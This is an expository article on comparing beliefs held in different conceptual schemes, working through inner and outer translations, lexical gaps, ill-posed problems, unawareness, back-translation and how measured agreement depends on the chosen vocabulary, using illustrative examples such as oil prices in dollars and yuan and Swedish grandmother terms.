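# Comparing beliefs across different conceptual schemes

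## What is needed to compare two agents' beliefs

Comparing beliefs across different conceptual schemes is a problem in epistemology and the philosophy of language. A conceptual scheme is a way of dividing the world into kinds, properties and relations. When two agents divide it differently, one may believe a statement that the other cannot express exactly, and it becomes unclear what it would mean for them to agree. Historians of science face this problem when they ask whether an eighteenth-century chemist and a modern one hold rival opinions about the same thing. Translators, survey designers and people who merge databases face it too.

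Comparing two people's beliefs looks trivial when they share a vocabulary, because we can just subtract one person's probability of rain tomorrow from the other's. The difference is meaningful only because both probabilities are for the same proposition, which a shared vocabulary lets us take for granted. If their vocabularies differ, someone has to check that the propositions are the same.

### Belief states and translation maps

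Every agent has a conceptual basis, the set of distinctions it uses to build every proposition it can believe or doubt. An agent's belief state consists of the propositions it can build from this basis and its attitudes toward them. An attitude may be plain acceptance or a credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability.

In *Do You Know What I Mean?*, the economists Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin (2025) model belief as acceptance. They define a language as a pair (L, B). L is a set of statements closed under "not", "and" and "or", so anyone who can express two statements can also deny and combine them. B is the subset of L that the agent takes to be true. B also determines which statements imply which others for that agent. For example, someone whose B includes "no mammal lays eggs" treats an egg-laying mammal as a contradiction, while another person might treat it as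 a rarity.

Comparing two agents' beliefs requires a translation map and a measure of difference. The translation map T assigns to each statement of one agent a statement, or a range of statements, of the other. The measure then compares the agents' attitudes to the paired statements. For credences, the simplest measure is |c₁(s) − c₂(T(s))|, so if the first agent gives 0.7 to s and the second gives 0.5 to its translation, they differ by 0.2. This number does not show whether T is a good translation, because a bad one also produces a number.

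A language can lack a word for a concept that its speakers have. *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons* (Khishigsuren, Bella and colleagues, 2022) counts a concept as a "lexical gap" in a language when speakers can express it only through a free combination of words. By that standard "father's elder brother" is a gap in English, though every English speaker understands it. The paper's catalogue of kinship terms lists 37,370 of these missing words across 699 languages. Vocabularies are convenient examples because they are easy to inspect, but they are relevant to belief only when the speaker also lacks the longer phrase or doesn't use it.

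### Four kinds of mismatch

A term in one language may have no counterpart in another. Khishigsuren and colleagues cite the linguist Anna Wierzbicka's view that Warlpiri, an Australian Indigenous language, has no word for colour, which leaves "what is your favourite colour?" without a short equivalent. Guerdjikova and colleagues describe a harder case, in which an English speaker knows about the platypus but a Spanish speaker believes that every animal is either a mammal or an egg-layer, never both. Her closest translation of "it is a platypus" is "it is a mammal and it lays eggs", which she considers a contradiction. If the English speaker has a credence of 0.9 that an animal is a platypus, the translation would give a credence of 0.9 in something the Spanish speaker considers impossible.

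One term in one language may also correspond to several in another. Korean has a word for cooked rice and another for uncooked rice, but none for rice in general, so a translator from English has to add a detail that the English sentence lacks. Adding the wrong detail can make the sentence contradict itself. Khishigsuren and colleagues found that leading machine translation systems of 2022 turned "My brother is younger than me" into Japanese that means "My elder brother is younger than me".

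When several terms merge into one, the translator has no choice to make, but information is lost. Northern Sami has *eahki* for a father's elder brother, *čeahci* for a father's younger brother and *eanu* for a mother's brother, and all three become "uncle" in English. Translating "uncle" into Northern Sami splits the term, so the translator needs information that the English word doesn't supply.

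Cross-cutting categories overlap, but neither contains the other. Javanese has terms for an elder brother, an elder sister and a younger sibling. A younger brother is both a "brother" in English and a "younger sibling" in Javanese, but the English term also covers elder brothers and the Javanese term also covers younger sisters. Translating in either direction therefore loses some information and requires some that the original doesn't provide. Guerdjikova and colleagues handle such cases by placing the original between two translations. The inner translation is the broadest target statement that implies the original, and the outer translation is the narrowest target statement that the original implies. Because categories can cross-cut, ranking vocabularies as simply richer or poorer is misleading. *Lexical Diversity in Kinship Across Languages and Dialects* (2023) points out that kinship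 vocabularies also differ in structure.

According to *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026), large multilingual dictionaries such as BabelNet often omit a language-specific meaning or attach it to a loose equivalent. Anyone who used such a dictionary as a translation map would find exact equivalents where none exist.

Some people think the difficulty is exaggerated. In a 2003 exchange on a mailing list about ontologies (the formal vocabularies that reasoning programs use), the computer scientist Drew McDermott argued that most differences between ontologies fall into a few types, and that "straightforward deductions" bridge them. For example, one ontology may have finer distinctions than another, or a predicate may take one more argument than its counterpart. Hayes (2003), in *Re: Cross-ontologies reasoning*, agreed, as long as the formal language is expressive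 enough. As an example, he defined "x and y are married" as "there is some z such that x, y and z stand in the three-place marriage relation".

They are surely right about differences of notation. Visser, Jones and colleagues, in *An Analysis of Ontology Mismatches*, likewise distinguish mismatches of explication, which concern how people write a scheme down, from mismatches of conceptualisation, which concern the scheme itself. But McDermott's own list includes a problem, because he allows that the missing argument "must be deleted or inferred somehow". Deduction is enough to delete the argument but not to recover it, because Hayes's formula guarantees that some z exists without specifying which one.

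### One grandmother, two words

The gap between deleting and recovering is easier to see with numbers. English "grandmother" covers two Swedish words, *mormor* for the mother's mother and *farmor* for the father's mother (Omniglot, *Family words in Swedish*). Which word applies depends on the grandchild, so a woman with a son and a daughter is *farmor* to the son's children and *mormor* to the daughter's (The Local, *How to talk about family in Swedish*, 2022). The example here therefore uses one grandchild with two living grandmothers.

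Jane, who speaks English, has a credence of 0.6 that exactly one of the child's grandmothers will visit on Sunday. She has not said which side. Let m be the credence that *mormor* alone will visit and f the credence that *farmor* alone will. These two outcomes exclude each other, and between them they cover every way in which exactly one grandmother can come. Hence

m + f = 0.6,

and Jane's statement fixes nothing further. The pairs (0.6, 0), (0.3, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.5) all fit, as does every other pair of non-negative numbers with that sum. The word "exactly" matters here. Had Jane said "at least one", the credences in "*mormor* will visit" and "*farmor* will visit" could add up to anything from 0.6 to 1.2, because a joint visit counts towards both.

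Astrid and Björn both speak Swedish. Astrid holds m = 0.5 and f = 0.1, while Björn holds m = 0.1 and f = 0.5. When we translate their beliefs into English, both give 0.6 to "exactly one grandmother will visit", so both agree perfectly with Jane. Yet they differ from each other by 0.4 on both Swedish statements. If we instead translate Jane's belief into Swedish, her credence that *mormor* alone will visit lies somewhere between 0 and 0.6, so it could differ from Astrid's by anywhere from 0 to 0.5.

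That range may reflect our ignorance of Jane's belief. She may well have an opinion about the sides that she did not mention, which we could find out by asking her. But the same credence could belong to a small child who knows that two old women come on Sundays and has no idea that either is anybody's mother. The arithmetic would be identical, but the range would then reflect the absence of a belief, because the child has no value of m for us to discover.

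### Hadamard's three conditions

Mathematicians test problems like this by asking whether they are well-posed. A problem is well-posed if it has a solution for any data, the solution is unique, and the solution varies continuously with the data. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed. Jacques Hadamard proposed the first two conditions in 1902 and stressed the third in 1923. Richard Courant gave the full definition, according to *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics* (Almasy, 2009).

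Hadamard illustrated discontinuity with Laplace's equation, which can describe a steady distribution of heat. If the data prescribed along one edge are a ripple of height 1/n, where a larger n means a finer ripple, then the solution at distance y from the edge has a ripple of height cosh(ny)/n. For n = 10, the ripple is 0.1 high at the edge and about 1,100 high at y = 1. As n grows, the data shrink towards zero while the solution grows without limit.

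Almasy explains why such behaviour is typical of inverse problems, which run from effect back to cause. The direct problem, from cause to effect, usually loses information, and the inverse problem must be solved without it. The grandmother case has the same form, since going from Swedish to English means adding two numbers and going back means recovering them from their sum. Almasy uses the term "invisible objects" for whatever a linear map sends to zero, because adding one to a solution doesn't change the data. Here the invisible object is a transfer that raises m and lowers f by the same amount, which leaves the English credence at 0.6.

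A comparison of beliefs can fail each condition.

- **Existence.** The platypus has no counterpart for the Spanish speaker, so no acceptable translation exists. Careless reports can have the same effect. If Jane gives 0.6 to exactly one visitor and 0.5 to none, her credences add up to 1.1, and no set of Swedish credences that obeys the rules of probability could produce them.
- **Uniqueness.** Jane's 0.6 is compatible with infinitely many pairs (m, f).
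- **Continuity.** Suppose a translator must choose one Swedish word and picks the grandmother who has made more of the past visits. If the maternal grandmother made 51 of the last 100, Jane's whole 0.6 goes to *mormor*. If she made 49, it goes to *farmor*, and Jane's supposed credence in *mormor* drops from 0.6 to 0. Her distance from Astrid jumps from 0.1 to 0.5 on the strength of two visits.

Continuity depends on the choice of distance. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Ill-posed problems* defines stability relative to one distance on the data and another on the solutions, and requires that small changes in the data produce only small changes in the solutions. If the distance between solutions depended only on the sum m + f, then (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6) would be at distance zero and the jump would vanish. So the measure of difference used in the second step of a comparison partly determines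 whether the first step counts as stable.

Mathematicians solve many useful ill-posed problems by adding information, so the Encyclopedia of Mathematics rejects Hadamard's claim that problems drawn from physical reality must always be well-posed. When a problem has infinitely many solutions, one method is to choose the solution nearest to a reference point. With (0, 0) as the reference, Jane's 0.6 becomes (0.3, 0.3), which looks neutral. With (0.4, 0) as the reference, it becomes (0.5, 0.1), which matches Astrid's beliefs exactly. Both answers are stable and unique, but each depends on a reference point chosen by the person making the comparison rather than by Jane.

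### One-to-one and unique

Describing all these problems as the lack of a one-to-one translation confuses two faults, since a translation can fail to be one-to-one or fail to be unique. A translation is one-to-one if it pairs each item on one side with exactly one item on the other, and unique if it is the only one that meets the stated requirements.

The map from Swedish to English is unique but not one-to-one. *Mormor* (mother's mother) and *farmor* (father's mother) both translate to "grandmother", and no competent translator would propose anything else. The map back to Swedish is also unique if it can return a set, since a credence of 0.6 in "grandmother" then maps to all pairs of credences in *mormor* and *farmor* that sum to 0.6. Rival maps arise only if we require a single pair, which is probably why people confuse not being one-to-one with not being unique.

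Two conceptual schemes can match in structure in more than one way, as a children's game shows. Two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that sum to 15 wins. If the numbers are arranged in a square with rows 2 7 6, 9 5 1 and 4 3 8, the winning triples are exactly the rows, columns and diagonals, so the game has the same structure as noughts and crosses. The square pairs each number with a different cell, but rotating or reflecting it gives another pairing that works equally well, and there are eight such pairings in all.

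Suppose Ann, who thinks in numbers, assigns probability 0.8 to the opponent opening with 2. Bo, who thinks in cells, assigns 0.8 to the opponent opening in the top left corner and 0.1 to the bottom right. In the square as written, 2 is in the top left corner, so Ann and Bo agree exactly. If the square is rotated 180 degrees, 2 is in the bottom right corner, and their probabilities for that move differ by 0.7.

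Neuhaus (2018), in *What is an Ontology?*, gives the example of two statements, "nothing is both a dog and a German shepherd" and "nothing is both biology and chemistry". They have the same logical form, and a one-to-one mapping between their terms turns either into the other, but the first is false and the second is true. If we compared only the form of people's beliefs, we would conclude that a person who accepts the first statement agrees with a person who accepts the second. According to Neuhaus, the choice of words and the explanatory notes around them establish what a formal theory is about.

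The two faults affect a claim of agreement differently. When a map merges terms, the claim can be correct about the merged statement while disagreement remains about the distinctions it omits, as between Astrid and Björn. Only a more specific statement from Jane would help, if she can give one, because the correspondence between the languages is already known. When several maps are admissible, the claim may be true under one and false under another. In this case, a little information about the correspondence can rule out most of the maps. Telling Ann and Bo that 2 is the top left corner reduces the eight maps to two, and placing 7 as well leaves one. W. V. Quine's thesis of the indeterminacy of translation is that, for natural languages, rival maps can fit all possible evidence, with no further fact to decide between them.

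Even then, some comparisons would be possible. All eight maps put the number 5 in the centre, so if Ann gives probability 0.9 to an opening with 5 and Bo gives 0.2 to an opening in the centre, they disagree by 0.7 whichever map we use.

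## Translating between vocabularies that divide the world differently

Ann's numbers and Bo's cells match one for one, so the only open question is which of the eight maps to use. Many other vocabularies describe the same things but divide them in different places, so a translator can only approximate. Guerdjikova and colleagues work out when a best approximation exists and what it is.

Their main example is the price of a barrel of oil. One trader thinks in steps of $10. He can believe that the price is at least $40, or that it is between $20 and $80, but he has no thought that corresponds to "above $75". The other trader thinks in steps of 100 yuan, and ¥100 is worth exactly $15. When she believes that the price is between ¥500 and ¥700, her belief covers $75 to $105, and neither end falls on one of his boundaries. (All these intervals include their lower end and exclude their upper one.)

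The inner translation of her statement is "between $80 and $100". Whenever it is true, so is her statement, and he can't widen it by a single step without including prices she rules out. The outer translation is "between $70 and $110". It is true whenever her statement is, and he can't narrow it without excluding prices she allows. Some of her statements can be translated exactly. For example, "between ¥400 and ¥600" is "between $60 and $90".

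### Three conditions on a translation

To calculate with a language, Guerdjikova and colleagues treat two statements as one if the agent takes each to imply the other. The resulting statements form a Boolean algebra, a structure in which "and", "or" and "not" obey the ordinary laws of logic. Implication orders the statements from the most specific, a contradiction, to the most general, a tautology. If both traders take the price to be between $0 and $120, the dollar trader has twelve bins. Each of his statements corresponds to a set of these bins, so he has 2¹² = 4,096 statements. The yuan trader has eight bins and so 2⁸ = 256 statements.

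This step assumes that agents are logically omniscient, meaning they notice every equivalence among their own statements. Real people often miss some, and the model cannot represent someone who accepts a statement but doubts a longer, equivalent one.

A translation in this model has four parts, an inner and an outer operator in each direction. Write T⁻ for inner and T⁺ for outer. The first condition ties the outer operator in one direction to the inner operator in the other. For any statement η of hers and any statement λ of his,

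η implies T⁻(λ) if and only if T⁺(η) implies λ.

The left side is an implication between yuan statements, and the right side is one between dollar statements. Suppose η is ¥500–700 and λ is $70–110. The inner translation of λ is ¥500–700, which η implies, and the outer translation of η is $70–110, which implies λ, so both sides hold. If the outer translation of η were instead given as $60–110, the left side would still hold but the right side would fail, since $60–110 doesn't imply $70–110. The condition therefore rules out any outer translation that is looser than necessary and, in the same way, inner translations that are too tight.

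The second condition requires the inner translation of a statement to imply the outer one, as $80–100 implies $70–110. The third requires that, when the agents agree on what is possible, the inner translation of "not η" be the negation of the outer translation of η. For example, the broadest dollar statement that guarantees a price outside ¥500–700 is "not between $70 and $110". A translation that meets all three conditions is consistent.

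Even a consistent translation may not preserve both "and" and "or". Inner translation preserves "and" but not always "or", while outer translation preserves "or" but not always "and". For example, the yuan trader's ¥400–600 translates exactly to $60–90. But if we split it into "¥400–500 or ¥500–600" and take the inner translation of each half, we get "$60–70 or $80–90", which omits $70–80. So the result can depend on whether we translate a person's view whole or in parts.

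The difference between inner and outer translations matters even more when the statements come from different people. Suppose one yuan trader believes a price is ¥400–500 and another believes it is ¥500–600. Their beliefs contradict each other, but the outer translations, $60–80 and $70–90, could both be true. Conversely, two dollar traders who believe the price is $70–90 and $80–110 could both be right, but the inner translations of their beliefs, ¥500–600 and ¥600–700, contradict each other. A translator who reports only one approximation can therefore hide a real disagreement or suggest one that doesn't exist.

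### A single space behind both languages

Guerdjikova and colleagues derive a shared world from the translation between the two agents, rather than assuming at the start that both describe the same one. They use a joint state space, which is a set of possible situations where every statement of either agent corresponds to a definite subset and each agent's own implications are preserved. Their main theorem is that a translation meets the three conditions exactly when there is a joint state space in which it gives the best approximations. The inner translation of an event is then the union of all the target language's events that lie inside it, and the outer translation is the intersection of all those that contain it.

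It is easy to check that best approximations in a joint space meet the conditions, but harder to build the space from the translation. The proof builds each state by choosing as many statements as possible from the two languages without contradiction and including whatever they imply in either language. For oil between $0 and $120, each state amounts to a pair of overlapping bins. "$70–80" and "¥400–500" form a state because they overlap between $70 and $75, but "$70–80" and "¥600–700" do not overlap, so they form none. There are 16 overlapping pairs, and neither trader can tell all of them apart.

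The theorem requires both languages to be complete, which means that any collection of statements, however large, has a narrowest statement that covers it and a broadest statement that implies every member. A finite vocabulary is always complete, but an infinite one may not be. For example, a speaker who can combine only finitely many price intervals, each with fractions as end points, has no inner translation of "below √2 dollars". "Below 1.4 dollars" implies it, but "below 1.41 dollars" is broader and also implies it, and "below 1.414 dollars" is broader still. She can come as close as she likes to √2, but there is always a broader statement that still implies the original.

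### What happens to credences

The paper gives the traders no credences, so this example uses invented ones. The dollar trader assigns 0.20 to $70–80, 0.25 to $80–90, 0.15 to $90–100 and 0.10 to $100–110. The inner translation of ¥500–700 covers the middle two bins, for a total credence of 0.40. The outer translation covers all four, for a total of 0.70. His credence in the yuan statement therefore lies between 0.40 and 0.70.

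A translator who wants one number might spread the dollar trader's credence evenly within each bin. Half of the 0.20 then lies above $75 and half of the 0.10 lies below $105, which gives 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.55. If the yuan trader's credence is also 0.55, their apparent agreement depends on the translator's assumption of an even spread, because the dollar trader has no view about where in a bin the price will fall. Assuming that prices cluster at the bottom of each bin would give 0.50, and assuming that they cluster at the top would give 0.60.

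The range is still informative. If the yuan trader held 0.80, the two would differ by at least 0.10 and at most 0.40, so we would know that they disagree, but not exactly by how much. If the yuan trader held 0.55, the difference could be anything from 0 to 0.15.

Dempster (1967), in *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*, studied the ranges like this that arise when a probability measure is carried through a mapping that sends each point of one space to several points of another. In the oil case, $80–90 lies wholly inside ¥500–600, but $70–80 straddles the boundary between ¥400–500 and ¥500–600. The lower probability of a yuan range counts only the dollar bins wholly inside it, while the upper probability also counts the bins that partly overlap it.

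These ranges don't add up like ordinary probabilities. If the dollar trader also puts 0.05 on $60–70, his range for ¥400–500 is 0.05 to 0.25, and his range for ¥500–600 is 0.25 to 0.45. Adding the endpoints would give 0.30 to 0.70 for ¥400–600, but ¥400–600 corresponds exactly to $60–90, on which his credence is 0.50. The 0.20 on $70–80 all falls within ¥400–600, even though nothing determines how much of it falls on each side of ¥500. Someone who recorded only the separate ranges would lose this fact.

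As with Jane and the small child, a range can mean either that we don't know someone's credence or that they don't have one. Fagin and Halpern (1990), in *A New Approach to Updating Beliefs*, describe inner and outer conditional probabilities as the best approximations to a true value when we lack information. The dollar trader has no such value, so his range is better understood as a constraint on what he could come to believe. Guerdjikova and colleagues cite earlier work by Piermont on agents who add a new statement to their language. In that work, the probability of the new event must lie between the probabilities of its inner and outer translations. If the dollar trader learned to think in yuan and kept his old credences, he could adopt any value from 0.40 to 0.70 for ¥500–700.

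### The common language

The two traders could instead use only the statements that translate exactly, their common language. His boundaries fall on multiples of $10 and hers on multiples of $15, so they share only the multiples of $30. Between $0 and $120 this leaves four blocks and 16 statements, compared with 4,096 statements in his language and 256 in hers. A joint language that could express everything either of them can would need 16 blocks, and therefore 2¹⁶ = 65,536 statements.

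The common language is small, but it can settle questions that the approximations leave open. Suppose the yuan trader's 0.55 on ¥500–700 is made up of 0.10 on ¥500–600 and 0.45 on ¥600–700, and that she puts 0.05 on ¥400–500. Her credence in ¥400–600 is then 0.15. The dollar trader has a credence of 0.50 in $60–90, which is the same range. They disagree by 0.35 about a range that both can express exactly, although the even spread made them appear to agree about ¥500–700.

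When one language can express everything that the other can, the comparison is simpler. The poorer language is then the common language, and the richer one can serve as the joint language. English and Swedish words for grandmothers are an example, with Swedish as the richer language. Guerdjikova and colleagues credit the philosopher Rudolf Carnap with first raising the issue of translation between languages in 1937. They note that his analysis of mappings that preserve implication applies when one language is finer than the other, as Swedish is here. His analysis does not cover the oil traders, because each has distinctions that the other lacks.

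### Possibilities that one agent has never considered

So far, both traders have agreed on which prices are possible and differed only in how finely they divide them and where they draw the boundaries. Guerdjikova and colleagues use the term "coarse awareness" for an agent's lack of a distinction. Under restricted awareness, an agent instead overlooks a possibility entirely and in effect treats it as false.

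Suppose the yuan trader knows that oil prices can fall below zero and the dollar trader has never thought of it. Her statement "below ¥200" then includes negative prices. Its inner translation is "below $30", which for him means from $0 to $30. It has no outer translation, because even his most general statement leaves out negative prices. An extra symbol, *, marks the gap and stands for everything he is aware of and possibly more. He can't divide it into parts, and it may have no negation. His credence in "below $30" gives a lower bound for "below ¥200", but none of his credences gives an upper bound. For the same reason, "it is a platypus" has no outer translation for the Spanish speaker.

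Negation needs more care here too. The dollar trader's "below $30" translates exactly as "from ¥0 to ¥200", and he denies it by saying "at least $30". If the yuan trader denies her version, her denial also covers prices below zero, which he never meant to include. The full form of the third condition therefore adds that, after negating the outer translation, the translator keeps only the part that the original speaker considers possible. This removes the negative prices and leaves "at least ¥200".

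Oil did trade below zero, though the contract was for West Texas Intermediate, not the Brent crude in the paper's example. The US futures regulator, the CFTC (2021), reports that the May 2020 contract settled at −$37.63 a barrel on April 20, 2020. The trading system at the broker Interactive Brokers didn't show customers negative prices or let them enter orders at those prices, and the firm initially put its customers' losses at more than $82.57 million. Yet the regulator found that the firm had been on notice that prices could go negative. Its staff could express a possibility that its software couldn't, so it would have been a mistake to infer the firm's beliefs from the software's vocabulary.

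According to Guerdjikova and colleagues, an agent with restricted awareness must assign incorrect probabilities to some statements, whereas coarse awareness alone doesn't imply any error. For example, the dollar trader's certainty that the price will be at least $0 is mistaken, even if all his other opinions about oil are sensible.

Economists had a model of such gaps two decades earlier. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) starts from a proof by Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini that a standard model with a single state space can't represent the gaps properly. Given a few plausible requirements, an agent in such a model who is unaware of anything is unaware of everything and knows nothing. Heifetz and colleagues therefore use many state spaces, ordered by how much their vocabularies can express. With three basic facts p, q and r, there are eight spaces, one for each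 subset of the facts. In the space for q alone, each state makes q true or false, but r is neither, because that space's vocabulary doesn't include it. An agent is unaware of r when every state she considers possible belongs to a space without r, so she is also unaware of r's negation.

Heifetz and colleagues apply the model to the sale of a firm worth 100 Taler. The owner knows that a lawsuit might lower its value by 10, but has never thought of an innovation that might raise its value by 10. The buyer has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit. At a price of 100, the owner believes he is selling something worth 90 or 100, and the buyer believes she is getting something worth 100 or 110. Each also expects the other to value the firm at 100. Both strictly prefer to trade, and it is common knowledge that both are willing. They show that this combination is impossible in a standard model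 in which agents know only truths.

If we compared the two parties to the sale only in the vocabulary they share, we would conclude that they agree, since both accept 100 Taler as the value of the firm. We would miss why each is glad of the deal. Heifetz and colleagues connect their state spaces by projections, which run only from a richer vocabulary to a poorer one. Projection alone cannot take us from the buyer's space to the owner's, because it has no way to add the lawsuit after dropping the innovation. Guerdjikova and colleagues make the same criticism more generally. They write that the older mappings are defined only for agents whose awareness is comparable, and they propose inner and outer translation for the other cases.

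### When a round trip proves exactness

Translators often check a translation by having someone else translate it back into the original language. If the result matches the original, the translation looks exact. In the model, whether this inference is valid depends on the operators used in each direction.

Guerdjikova and colleagues prove that a statement has an exact equivalent if and only if its inner and outer translations coincide. They also prove that this is equivalent to getting the original statement back after two outer translations, and to getting it back after two inner translations. A round trip with one inner and one outer translation is a weaker test, because every statement with an exact equivalent passes it, but so do some statements without one.

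Their counterexample, illustrated here with temperatures, uses one language with two basic statements and another with three. One person distinguishes only "below 20 degrees" from "20 degrees or more". Another distinguishes "cold" (below 15), "mild" (15 to 25) and "warm" (25 or more). The inner translation of "20 degrees or more" is "warm". The outer translation back is the narrowest statement in the first person's language that "warm" implies, which is the original "20 degrees or more". Yet "warm" doesn't mean "20 degrees or more", since it leaves out a day of 22 degrees. Using outer translations in both directions reveals the difference, because "20 degrees or more" becomes "mild or warm", which then becomes "any temperature at all".

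The oil prices behave in the same way:

| Round trip through dollars | Starting from ¥400–600 | Starting from ¥500–700 |
|---|---|---|
| Inner, then outer | ¥400–600 | ¥500–700 |
| Outer, then inner | ¥400–600 | ¥500–700 |
| Outer, then outer | ¥400–600 | ¥400–800 |
| Inner, then inner | ¥400–600 | Contradiction |

The last entry is a contradiction because $80–100 runs from about ¥533 to ¥667, and no bin of 100 yuan fits inside it.

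Real translators don't say whether their translations are too narrow or too broad. In *Assessing the use of back translation*, Behr examined back-translation as a way of finding errors, using records from the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey. She compared the official back-translation check with repeat checks by other people and with native speakers' judgements of the translation itself. The people who repeated the check were inconsistent in the flaws they found. Back-translation did uncover problems, but it also raised a number of false alarms and missed many real problems.

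The mixed round trip is one explanation for the hidden problems, since the first translator may narrow a question and the second may broaden it by the same amount. It can't explain the false alarms, because in the model an exact translation survives every kind of round trip. A false alarm must therefore come from something the model leaves out, such as poor wording by the back-translator.

### Where the cross-language implications come from

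All of these calculations use the fact that ¥100 is worth $15. Guerdjikova and colleagues say that certain dollar and yuan statements refer to the same event "from our external perspective". Neither trader's language contains that information, which consists of implications across languages, such as the implication from "$80–100" to "¥500–700". Guerdjikova and colleagues prove that every consistent translation corresponds to exactly one set of such implications. If the languages are complete, the implications determine a unique translation once someone has supplied them.

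The three conditions can't show whether the implications are right. Suppose an observer wrongly believes that ¥100 is worth $20. Every yuan boundary now falls on a dollar boundary, so each of the yuan trader's statements has an exact translation. All three conditions hold, and a joint state space exists. The wrong translation even looks better than the right one, because it has no gaps between inner and outer.

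Using the wrong exchange rate, ¥5 to the dollar, also changes whether the traders' beliefs count as compatible, even though neither trader has changed their mind. "Between ¥500 and ¥700" becomes "between $100 and $140". The dollar trader has put 0.10 on $100–110 and has only 0.25 left for all the prices below $60 or above $110, so his credence in the new translation is at most 0.35. The yuan trader's credence of 0.55, which was compatible with the dollar trader's beliefs at the true rate, is now at least 0.20 too high to match them.

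Someone therefore has to know how the languages are related, and the model doesn't specify who. If one agent's language includes the other's, that agent could know the implications herself, as a Swedish speaker who knows English does with the words for grandmother. In the oil example neither trader can, but a third person who divides prices into steps of $5 could, because her boundaries include both of theirs. Guerdjikova and colleagues note that, in general, neither agent alone can understand a joint language. Traders can look up an exchange rate, but most pairs of vocabularies have no equivalent, so an interpreter has to infer the implications from what the speakers say and do.

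## Why measured agreement depends on the vocabulary chosen

Suppose the interpreter finds an exact, one-to-one translation between two people's vocabularies. We can then tell whether they believe the same thing. But if they don't, we may be unable to say how close their beliefs are, because common measures of closeness depend on which terms we treat as basic.

The philosopher David Miller used a weather example to make this point in the 1970s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was criticizing an account of how close a false theory comes to the truth, but the example works just as well for comparing two people's beliefs. Ruth predicts that tomorrow will be hot, rainy and windy. Omar predicts cold, rainy and windy, and Carla predicts cold, dry and still. Omar differs from Ruth on one count and Carla differs from her on all three, so Omar's prediction seems much closer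 to Ruth's.

We can describe the same forecasts in a vocabulary that keeps "hot" but replaces "rainy" and "windy" with "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan." A day is Minnesotan if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry. It is Arizonan if it is either hot and windy or cold and still.

| Forecaster | First vocabulary | Second vocabulary | Differences from Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | hot, rainy, windy | hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | none |
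| Omar | cold, rainy, windy | cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 1 in the first, 3 in the second |
| Carla | cold, dry, still | cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 3 in the first, 1 in the second |

Carla is now closer to Ruth than Omar is, even though nobody has changed their mind and the translation loses nothing. There is no logical reason to prefer either vocabulary. In the first, "Minnesotan" is a compound and "rainy" is simple, but a person who grew up with the second would define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan", which is as long and as correct as the first vocabulary's definition of "Minnesotan".

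Three yes-or-no terms distinguish eight kinds of day, and we can assign the eight descriptions to the eight kinds of day in 8! = 40,320 ways, each giving a different vocabulary. Reordering the terms or swapping a term for its negation doesn't change the number of differences between two forecasts, which leaves 40,320/48 = 840 distinct sets of distances. Any two different forecasts are one term apart in some of these sets and three apart in others. If all vocabularies are equally good, counting differences shows only whether two complete forecasts are identical.

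### Are some terms better than others?

Most people will feel that rain is a real feature of the world and that Minnesotan weather is a philosopher's invention. Nelson Goodman's "grue" is the best-known test of that feeling. An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future time, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" conflict about the emeralds that nobody examines before that time. The mention of a time in grue's definition doesn't show that grue is more artificial than green, because a speaker who starts from grue and "bleen", which swaps green and blue in the definition, has to mention the time to define green.

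In *Not Enough There There*, Titelbaum (2010) argues that philosophers have underestimated this kind of result. He thinks it affects any account of how to draw conclusions from evidence, because statements of evidence don't contain enough information to favour some conclusions over others.

One reply is that only some predicates pick out genuine properties, and that developed science is our best guide to which. (David Lewis also used natural properties as a constraint on interpretation.) According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an apparently cogent objection is that we couldn't estimate closeness to the truth without first knowing which predicates those are. For example, suppose a fourth forecaster, Dana, predicts cold, dry and windy, and we learn only that the day is rainy. The first vocabulary guarantees that Omar's forecast is closer to the truth than Dana's. The second doesn't,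 because if the day is also hot and windy, Omar is wrong on three counts in that vocabulary and Dana on two.

The encyclopedia also describes a solution that spreads probability over the candidate sets of genuine properties. This works quite well for the forecasters. Let q be our credence that the first vocabulary is the right one and 1 − q our credence that the second is. Omar's expected distance from Ruth is then q + 3(1 − q), and Carla's is 3q + (1 − q), so Omar is closer whenever q is above one half. At q = 0.8, the distances are 1.4 and 2.6. We only need to be fairly confident that rain is a better category than Minnesotan weather. The method is less useful when the two people disagree about which properties are genuine, since they will use different values of q.

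Pavel Tichý replied, more radically, that the translation isn't exact. He thought a possibility is partly defined by its neighbours, the possibilities that differ from it on only one basic term. Ruth's day and Omar's day are neighbours in the first vocabulary but not in the second. The same two days can't both be and not be neighbours, so at least one of the supposed equivalents must describe something else.

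This removes the contradiction, but it makes too many beliefs incomparable, when the aim was to measure the distance between them. Physicists can formulate classical mechanics with either mass and position or mass and momentum as basic, and they normally regard these as versions of one theory. If a possibility's neighbours are part of what it is, we can no longer safely assume this.

### Agreement on every term, disagreement on the whole

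With credences, the choice of terms can hide a disagreement completely. Two more forecasters, Ines and Karl, consider only heat and rain.

| | Hot, rainy | Hot, dry | Cold, rainy | Cold, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Karl | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Ines and Karl both give 0.5 to "hot" and 0.5 to "rainy", so comparing them term by term shows perfect agreement. But Ines gives 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 to "Minnesotan", which means "hot if and only if rainy", and Karl gives it 0.2. If we take "hot" and "Minnesotan" as the basic terms instead, the term-by-term comparison shows differences of 0 and 0.6. Ines expects heat and rain to occur together or not at all, while Karl expects one without the other, and we can't discover this difference by asking about heat and rain separately.

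We can avoid choosing basic terms by considering every statement that the four kinds of day allow. The total variation distance is the largest difference between two people's credences in any such statement, and for Ines and Karl it is 0.6. Another standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of p log₂(p/q) over the four kinds of day, where p is Ines's credence and q is Karl's. Here it is 1.2 bits. Both measures use only the four pairs of credences, so they don't depend on what anyone calls the days.

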